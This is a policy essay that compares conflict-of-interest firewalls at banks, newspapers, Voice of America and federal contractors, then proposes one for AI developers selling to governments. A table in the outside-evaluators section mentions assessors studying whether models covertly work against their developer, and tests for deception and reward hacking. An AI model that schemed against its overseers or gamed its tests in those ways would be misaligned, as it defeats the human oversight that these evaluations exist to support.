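Many organisations sell things to people they are also supposed to judge impartially. A newspaper reviews restaurants that advertise in it, and an investment bank rates the shares of companies it would like as clients. The usual safeguard is a firewall, a set of rules that stops the people who sell from influencing the people who judge. After the best-studied firewall was introduced at American investment banks, bias fell sharply at the firms that regulators had punished but stayed strong at other large banks, which had a weaker version.

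### Investment banks and their analysts

Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares. Many also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy, and a harsh report can lose the bank a client. At one point in the late 1990s, analysts at American banks and brokers issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", according to research summarised in GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's auditors. Regulators alleged that bankers had helped decide what analysts earned, and had implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients.

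In April 2003 ten large banks settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) puts the total cost at $1,387.5 million, of which Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney owed $400 million. Two more banks accepted much the same terms in 2004. The Global Research Analyst Settlement, as regulators called it, had five main rules:

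- Bankers had no say in analysts' pay or evaluations, and pay could not depend on banking revenue.
- Senior management set the research budget without the bankers' input.
- Bankers had no say in which companies the analysts covered.
- Analysts stayed out of sales pitches.
- The two departments worked in separate places, and could generally discuss business only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present.

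Each bank also had to publish its analysts' past ratings and hire an independent monitor to check its procedures. The industry's self-regulatory bodies introduced rules from 2002 that set up a weaker firewall at other firms. Those rules also kept bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay, but did not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts.

The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations had fallen to three to one by June 2003, but this is poor evidence that the firewall worked, because the fall began in mid-2000, about two years before the first of the new rules. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) more usefully compares analysts whose firms had recently helped sell a company's shares with other analysts. Before the reforms, the analysts with this conflict were more likely to recommend buying the shares.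 According to GAO's summary, that bias largely disappeared afterwards, although these analysts were still more reluctant than others to say "hold" or "sell".

A later study, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017), compared the 12 banks that regulators had punished with banks they had not. It took analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2009 and measured how far each one was from the median for the same share. The bias was how much higher analysts rated a company than other analysts did when their own bank did business with it. At the punished banks, this bias fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other large banks.

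Both groups were under the industry-wide rules, so those rules evidently did little by themselves. Larocque thinks punishment made banks expect biased advice to cost them more. That is plausible, but the punished banks also had stricter rules and a monitor, and the study can't separate the effect of these from that of fearing another fine. Staff turnover seems to have mattered too. The remaining bias at the punished banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New recruits there showed none, although new recruits at the other banks did.

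The punished banks mostly kept to the rules. From 2005 to 2010 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's main self-regulator, checked their compliance with the settlement 36 times and found shortcomings in eight of those checks, mostly over disclosure. But one bank told the examiners that its systems had failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between bankers and analysts.

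The reforms also left some incentives untouched. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of other banks, some of which might later hire them. An analyst's first forecast of the year for a potential employer tended to be too optimistic and the last too pessimistic, which gives the bank an easy target to beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The reforms may also have done little for retail investors. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports on a study in which recommendations improved for institutional investors but not for retail investors.

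In 2010 the toy retailer Toys "R" Us invited ten banks to compete for work on selling its shares to the public. It asked to hear separately from each bank's analyst, to check that the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. FINRA found that each bank knew the analyst's performance would help decide who got the work, and that all ten offered favourable coverage, openly or by implication. In December 2014 it fined them $43.5 million in total. The share sale never took place. Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) stresses that no analyst attended the bankers' own pitches or explicitly promised good coverage, and presents FINRA's reading of its rules as broad. Even on the law firm's account, the customer got round the separation between analysts and bankers by telling the analysts directly what it wanted to hear.

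The settlement's special rules have ended. The SEC consented in December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal, defending the chaperone rule especially. Cook, who runs FINRA, replies in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's own rules have become stricter and cover more than 250 other firms. Cook also points out that several banks in the Toys "R" Us case broke the rules while they were under the settlement. They did, but the case is weak evidence of whether the chaperone rule worked, because that rule covered conversations between bankers and analysts.

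### The Los Angeles Times and the Staples Center

American newspapers rely on a custom known as "the wall", rather than a regulator, to keep advertisers out of the newsroom. *Breaching the wall* (Merritt, 2005) describes the custom as relatively recent in newspaper history. Under a strict version, advertising staff may know the general subject of a section but not which stories will appear or who is writing them.

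In the late 1990s Mark Willes, a former cereal executive, ran the Los Angeles Times's parent company. He promised to "use a bazooka, if necessary" against the wall between the newsroom and the business side, and the paper gave its sections business managers to work alongside the editors. *Crossing the Line* (1999), the paper's investigation of itself, reports that in December 1998 the paper became a "founding partner" of the Staples Center, a new sports arena, in a deal worth about $1.6 million a year. About $300,000 of that was to come from profits on joint ventures. On October 10, 1999, the paper devoted its whole Sunday magazine to the arena and split the advertising profits with it, without telling readers.

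The publisher, Kathryn Downing, said she had deliberately kept the arrangement from the editor, Michael Parks, because journalists who didn't know about it couldn't be influenced by it. There is some sense in that, but readers had no way to check what the journalists had known. The secrecy also kept Parks, the person best placed to object, from objecting. He had approved the special issue over a managing editor's protests, and later said he would have refused if he had understood the deal.

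Parks and several other editors knew about the deal before publication but did not stop it. Parks thought he had learned of it in mid-September, about a week before most of the magazine was printed. He complained to Downing, but they neither cancelled the issue nor told readers about the deal.

Outsiders, rather than the newsroom, exposed the Los Angeles Times's deal with Staples Center. Two other local papers, the Los Angeles Business Journal and New Times Los Angeles, reported the deal, and Salon's *Who really broke the L.A. Times-Staples Center story?* (1999) describes a quarrel over which of them reported it first. Most of the paper's journalists learned of it from the New York Times, more than two weeks after the magazine appeared. More than 300 of them then signed a petition, and Downing apologised.

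The Los Angeles Times handled the investigation better than the deal. Its media critic interviewed more than 125 people, and a retired managing editor edited the story. The editor, the publisher and the chief executive could not read it before publication, according to the newspaper's *A Business Deal Done --a Controversy Born*. In January 2000 the newspaper appointed someone to oversee its guidelines on cooperation between its editorial and business sides, OC Weekly reported.

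The $300,000 was about 0.03% of the paper's advertising revenue that year, which was close to $1 billion. A deal can evidently do a lot of damage to a company's credibility even when the sum is too small to matter financially.

### Voice of America

Voice of America (VOA) is a US government broadcaster for audiences abroad. Its firewall protects journalists from the officials who fund and run the broadcaster, so it guards against pressure from an owner rather than from customers. Since 1976 US law has required VOA's news to be accurate, objective and comprehensive. In June 2020 its parent agency set out the firewall in a detailed regulation, which barred officials from trying to influence coverage. Michael Pack, a Trump appointee who had just taken over the agency, repealed the regulation that October. In November a federal judge, citing the First Amendment, ordered Pack to stop interfering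 in the newsroom. The journalists kept some protection without the regulation, but they had to go to court for it.

The next conflict was over whether VOA would have a newsroom at all. In March 2025 Trump signed an order to shrink VOA's parent agency. Kari Lake, who was running the agency, sidelined 1,042 of VOA's 1,147 employees, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge orders restoration of Voice of America*. On March 7, 2026, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that Lake had held power unlawfully and that all her actions of the past year were void, WYSU (2026) reported. Later that month he ordered the staff back to work.

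In November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Lake had also broken the law by firing VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board approval the law requires (Focal News, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*, 2026). The court upheld that law, which Congress intended to protect editorial independence (Keys, *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*, 2026). The ruling came 20 months after the order that began the shutdown.

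Patsy Widakuswara, VOA's White House bureau chief, wrote in early 2026 that the broadcaster was producing limited content in a handful of languages and "broadcasting almost exclusively the administration's point of view", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Widakuswara was suing the government at the time, and she was describing the coverage rather than measuring it. But a broadcaster that loses nine-tenths of its staff will struggle to report independently even if no official changes a story. A government can legitimately decide how much broadcasting to pay for, so a firewall around editorial decisions will never protect the budget.

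### Federal contractors who judge other companies

Federal agencies often hire contractors to give advice or assess other companies' work. Purchasing rules require officials to check for organisational conflicts of interest before they award such a contract. One kind arises when a contractor has seen confidential information that would help it win a bid, and another when it has helped write the requirements for work it could later bid on. The kind closest to the bank analysts' problem is "impaired objectivity", in which a contractor's own interests could distort its advice.

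Suppose an agency hires a consultancy to test three companies' software, and the consultancy's sister company makes one of the three products. The consultancy offers a firewall that puts the testers in a separate building and forbids them to talk to the sister company. This would work well against leaks, but the testers and the managers who decide on their promotions would still know which result would be good for their employer.

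The Government Accountability Office, which rules on complaints from losing bidders, held in a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*, that a firewall is practically irrelevant to impaired objectivity, because the conflict belongs to the whole organisation rather than to particular employees. An agency can instead choose a different contractor, give the conflicted task to an unconnected firm or do that part of the work itself. It can also waive the conflict, which leaves the problem in place but makes an official accountable for it. An AI developer that assesses its own model's neutrality while selling the model to the government has the same kind of conflict.

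This approach is supported by an argument about incentives, without a before-and-after comparison like the one for the banks. The argument is still good, and it could explain why analysts at the unpunished banks stayed biased under rules that stopped bankers from influencing analysts' pay.

### Which features mattered

| | Banks under the settlement | Los Angeles Times in 1999 | Voice of America | Federal contractors |
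|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of pay | Bankers excluded | Publisher in charge of both sides | Government pays the staff | One company pays both teams |
| Hiring and firing | Bankers excluded from evaluations | Publisher above the editor | Board must approve the director's dismissal | One company employs both teams |
| Contact | Chaperoned | Encouraged | 2020 regulation barred officials from influencing coverage | Limited by the firewall |
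| Outside enforcement | Regulators and monitors | None | Courts | Agencies, and rulings on bidders' complaints |
| Public disclosure | Conflicts and past ratings | None until other papers reported the deal | Broadcasts are public | Mostly to the agency only |

The evidence is strongest for outside enforcement. Bankers were supposed to have no say in analysts' pay at any large bank, but analysts' bias fell sharply only at the banks where regulators had imposed penalties and monitors. Voice of America's journalists also got more help from judges than from their own agency. But the court rulings came slowly, and a newsroom can lose many of its staff and listeners in a year.

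Rules to keep bankers from influencing analysts' pay are probably necessary, since pay was one of the main ways bankers had influenced analysts, but firms can easily break them without being noticed. Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA took action over research conflicts against five firms outside the settlement, three of which had let bankers influence analysts' pay.

The evidence on hiring and firing is more indirect. Serafeim and Wu's results suggest that people bias their judgements in favour of whoever might employ them next. New recruits at the punished banks were unbiased, which suggests that recruitment or training can change a department's habits, although the study doesn't show which one did. VOA's law on dismissing its director gave Abramowitz a legal case he could win, but it could not keep the newsroom running in the meantime.

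The case for recording contact rests mostly on reasoning. GAO warns that the studies of bank analysts can't show how much any single rule contributed to the improvement, so nobody knows how much the chaperones helped, if at all. Some people told GAO that bankers and analysts could talk outside the office. Two of the monitors acknowledged that physical separation had limits, but their reports suggest that it reminded staff they weren't supposed to talk. Unlike a chaperone, a written log would also give an investigator a record to compare with later decisions.

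The Staples case gives some support for public disclosure, because the paper's leaders acted only after other papers had published the story. But it is only one case, and professional reporters exposed the deal. Disclosure may be much less effective when the information is technical and few outsiders have a reason to read it.

### The boss above the firewall

All these firewalls share a weakness: somebody senior is usually in charge of both sides. Even if a firewall stops salespeople from passing on a customer's wishes, the chief executive may still know them, perhaps from meeting the customer. The chief executive can then appoint a more accommodating head of research or cut the department's budget without mentioning the customer to anyone.

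The bank settlement did not fully separate research from banking. Senior managers still set the research budget and approved analysts' pay, which could reflect the results of the whole firm, including its banking business. State regulators and investors told GAO that analysts therefore knew a negative rating could reduce their income. Similarly, at the Los Angeles Times, Downing ran the business side and was also the editor's boss.

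A consumer group told GAO that banning firms from doing both jobs would eliminate the conflict. It probably would, but separate research firms would need another source of funding, and their new customers might have interests of their own. A less drastic option is to give someone other than the chief executive the final say over the senior judge's appointment, pay and dismissal. VOA's board has part of that power over the director. This arrangement helps only if the board is independent of the people it is supposed to restrain.

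## How could an AI developer keep government sales away from decisions on model behaviour?

An AI developer could put one person in charge of how its model answers political questions and keep everyone who sells to governments out of that person's decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they handle political bias, but neither account limits what sales staff may do or names the person who approves changes. Either company could have such a rule internally, but its users couldn't check whether anyone followed it.

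### What developers disclose

OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about who decides how its models behave. It says that a broad group from different departments approves its Model Spec. Anthropic publishes more of its working material, including the system prompt for Claude.ai, its full set of test prompts and examples of the traits it rewards in training. But it regularly revises those traits, and outsiders can't tell from the examples which one changed last or why.

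It is harder to establish who has the final say on model behaviour at Google, xAI and Meta, or whether they restrict their government sales staff. At xAI, the final say seems to belong to Elon Musk, who has publicly promised changes to Grok's answers. When Anthropic compared six models in November 2025, it used system prompts where they were public. It used one for Grok and one for Meta's Llama but none for Gemini or GPT-5, which suggests that Google and OpenAI hadn't published theirs.

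### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could protect an independent judge of how models answer political questions. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock market filing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's trustees are not necessarily independent of the government. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees. One runs a national security think tank, and another belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. These are ordinary qualifications for overseeing an AI company, but a trustee who had to resist an administration might also want to keep working with it.

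The seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. They jointly own one share with 50.1% of the vote, which they lose if the number of them in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

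The stated purpose of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to help the company balance profit against the public benefit, which is broad enough to include political neutrality. But a board would normally hear about a change to a system prompt only after something had gone wrong.

### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

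METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what such an evaluator can publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where those conclusions depended on the removed evidence. An auditor of political behaviour might lose less evidence this way, because material such as a complaint about tariffs wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

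METR assesses risks, incidents and safeguards at Anthropic. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged information from METR. The same limits would be a serious problem for a political audit, because when a government agency is a customer, its complaints about the model's answers could well be withheld too.

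On November 16, 2026, OpenAI also announced four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remits of three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fourth, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
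| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and probably its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating |

None of these remits includes political behaviour. Manipulation comes closest, but Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for it, not how the company handles officials' complaints. Apollo Research is looking for models that disobey their developer, so a model that favours the government because its developer trained it to would not count. An assessor could therefore do this work perfectly and still miss a political slant.

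The assessors also have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to internal messages would matter a great deal in a political audit, because a salesperson is more likely to pass on an official's complaint in a chat message than in a formal report.

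### A workable firewall

The developer could start by making one person responsible for its models' political behaviour. That person would approve every change to the behaviour policy, training, system prompts and filters that affects this behaviour, and would work outside sales and government relations. The board, not the chief executive, would approve the person's appointment, pay and dismissal. At Anthropic, the directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust could approve these decisions. Policy and legal staff could advise the person, but only in writing.

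Neither the owner nor the owner's team should receive a bonus that depends on government revenue. Stock is a harder problem because, if they own any in the company, a government threat to the whole business also puts their savings at risk. The developer could pay them more in cash and less in stock, which would reduce the conflict but probably not remove it.

The developer could also log every request a government makes about the model's answers, including remarks in meetings and phone calls. Whoever receives the request would record the date, the agency and, as closely as possible, the official's words. Complaints from opposition politicians and ordinary users would go into the same log, so that an auditor can compare how the developer treats each group.

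The reviewer should record a decision on each complaint before learning who complained. The log should then show the source, so that staff who suspect political pressure have the information they need to object. Suppose that in one year the team accepts 30 of 60 complaints from agencies and 15 of 60 from the opposition party. The agencies' complaints may have been better, but an auditor would know which decisions to read first.

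The owner writes down the reason for every change and whether the developer would make the same change if the other party had asked. Staff then test the old and new versions side by side. They could use Anthropic's paired prompts or OpenAI's bias test if the grader also recorded which side got the better answer. A general test can easily miss a shift of two points, so staff would need extra questions on the subject of the complaint.

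Any change the developer makes at a government's request applies only to that government's version. Changing the system prompt takes the least work, and training a separate model is the last resort. Some of the government's complaints will reveal real faults that the public version shares. The developer may fix those for everyone, but only after the owner has approved the fix and staff have tested it.

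The developer also publishes the wording of any contract term on what a model must, may or may not say. It can keep most of the rest of the contract confidential, including prices and technical details. A short list of these terms would have made it easier for reporters to find out what the Pentagon had asked of OpenAI.

Finally, an outside auditor checks all this and publishes the results. Several terms in existing audit agreements are worth copying. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo Research just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A political auditor would also need the complaint log and the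 right to interview sales staff.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect decisions. The owner could therefore be required to answer each finding publicly within, say, 60 days.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. In the long run, Anthropic wants their funding to come from a pooled fund or from governments, and it aims to propose, by December 15, 2026, ways for governments to support evaluators. Government money suits a political audit badly, because the government would be paying for an investigation of its own influence, though it may suit audits of whether a model is dangerous. For a political audit, a fund that several developers and charities paid into would be better, provided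 none of them could choose the auditor alone.

### An agency complains about the 2020 election

Suppose a federal agency has bought an assistant for its staff. An official asks it who won the 2020 presidential election, and it answers Joe Biden. The official tells the developer's account manager that the answer is ideological and asks for a fix.

The account manager logs the official's words and sends a standard reply explaining that a separate team handles such complaints. The account manager may not contact the researchers or promise anything.

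A reviewer who doesn't know where the complaint came from checks the answer. The result is a settled fact, so the reviewer rejects the claim that stating it is ideological. The reviewer also checks the tone. A sneer about Trump's voters would be a fault that the developer should fix for the public too, but the answer doesn't contain one. The reviewer recommends no change, and the owner agrees.

The agency may still want something different for its own staff, and the owner can allow some of it.

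| Possible change | Agency's assistant | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the official count | Yes | Yes, if the owner judges it an improvement for everyone |
| Add that Trump disputes the result | Yes, if the answer still states who won | Only on the same condition, and after testing |
| Decline all questions about elections, as outside the agency's work | Yes | No |
| Decline only questions about 2020 | No | No |
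| Call the result uncertain, or say that Trump won | No | No |

Declining only the question about the 2020 election would withhold a fact because it embarrasses one politician, even though this would not harm an official who already knows the answer. A developer that agreed to it would find it hard to refuse similar requests. An agency can reasonably ask for a ban on all election questions, however, because it may want its assistant to stick to the agency's work.

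The agency chooses the ban on all election questions. The developer adds a line to that agency's system prompt and does not change the public app's prompt, filters or training. Before the next public release, staff ask the old and new models who won the 2020 election, using 20 wordings ten times each. If the old model plainly named Biden in 199 of its 200 answers and the new one in 185, the owner would hold the release until somebody found the cause, even if the change was unintended.

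The developer then publishes an entry with the agency's name, the date, the subject, what the agency asked for, the new line in the prompt and the reason for refusing the rest. The entry leaves out the official's name. The auditor can read the full record, including the account manager's messages.

The agency might respond by suspending the assistant, as the General Services Administration's final clause allows. The developer can point out that truth-seeking is one of the government's own two principles, but it may still lose the contract, and the chief executive may be tempted to give way. Under the firewall, the chief executive could overrule the owner only in writing, with a copy to the board and the auditor, and the public entry would record the override.

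### Objections

Defence agencies will refuse to let developers publish some terms, occasionally for good reason. But the firewall is mainly there to protect the public model, which isn't secret. The developer could publish the number of log entries it had withheld and let an auditor with a security clearance read them. METR's experience suggests that readers can learn an evaluator's conclusions while much of the evidence stays confidential, although they have to trust the evaluator. A secret request known to only a few people could still be left out of the log, much as AT&T's secret room was hidden from its customers. If the request changed the public model, outsiders might still detect the change by testing.

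Giving a government customer a separate system prompt costs a developer very little. Training a separate model costs far more, but a large developer can evidently manage it, since Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov to national security customers. The expense is hardest to justify when an agency pays almost nothing for its chatbot. The developer could offer such an agency the ordinary model with a separate prompt, and refuse any contract terms that required more than that.

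Shared weights are a bigger problem. Even separate versions may start from the same trained model, and a developer that expects agencies to test for bias may adjust that model before it has sold anything. No official would have asked for the change, so the log would contain no request. Staff tests might detect the shift, but staff might think it was an improvement. The firewall is much better at blocking requests than at preventing changes made out of fear, and one company's internal rules can do little about the threats that cause that fear.

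Founders can override any internal rule if they control the company. At Anthropic, the trust's power over the board would make this more awkward, though perhaps not impossible if Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees. A written record would also discourage overrides, because the founders would have to explain themselves to customers and staff. Neither safeguard would help much at a company whose owner is openly trying to shift the model's politics, as Musk was with Grok, because a firewall only works if the person at the top wants even-handed answers and needs help resisting pressure.

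Conservatives can also reasonably object that the owner's team would have politics of its own. Nobody elected the team, and most models already lean left on several kinds of test. If it rejects officials' complaints, it could protect that lean from the only people powerful enough to challenge it. Blind review helps a little, since the team can't dismiss a complaint because of who sent it. The developer should also appoint reviewers from both parties, publish the direction of any slant in the current model, and let anyone appeal to the auditor. These measures wouldn't make the team neutral, but they would let outsiders see when it was wrong, which they can't do now.

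An elected government has a better claim than a company's staff to decide how the government's own assistant behaves. The firewall mostly allows for this, because an agency can change a lot about its own version. But winning an election doesn't give officials the same claim over the answers everyone else gets.

### Alternatives

A developer could decline government work whose terms address political content, or all government work. This policy is simple and easy for outsiders to check. It removes the motive to please a customer, but not the government's power to threaten the rest of the business. The work would also go to developers with fewer scruples. To stay neutral, the company would have to decline the same work when another party takes power.

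Declining only the contract terms that would affect the public model seems better than declining all government work. A firewall helps because someone outside the sales team has to decide which terms those are.

A developer could also offer every government the same terms, whichever party runs it. It would publish a standard contract with one set of prices and restrictions, much as common carriers had to. This would prevent it from giving a friendly administration a looser contract than a hostile one. But a model could still lean towards whoever held office, and its developer would be treating governments equally as long as the model favoured each in turn. Equal terms would also need a ban on political conditions from any government. Otherwise, a developer that accepted a clause on ideology from the US government would have to accept one from the Chinese government.

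Lawmakers could require developers to disclose government requests and contract terms about model content. If one developer discloses these as part of a voluntary firewall, officials may prefer competitors that disclose nothing. A law would avoid this problem by applying to all developers, including those whose owners would never have chosen to disclose.

However, the governing party would probably influence how the law was written and enforced. It could exempt its own agencies or investigate only the developers it disliked. Developers might also challenge the law as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

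Congress could require each agency to publish any request it makes to change a model's political answers, whether or not the developer agrees. The First Amendment would be less of an obstacle than if developers had to disclose the requests, because the government would be disclosing its own conduct. Developers too nervous to report a request also wouldn't have to. Officials could still make requests by telephone and not record them, but an auditor could catch some of these by comparing the agency's list with the developer's log.
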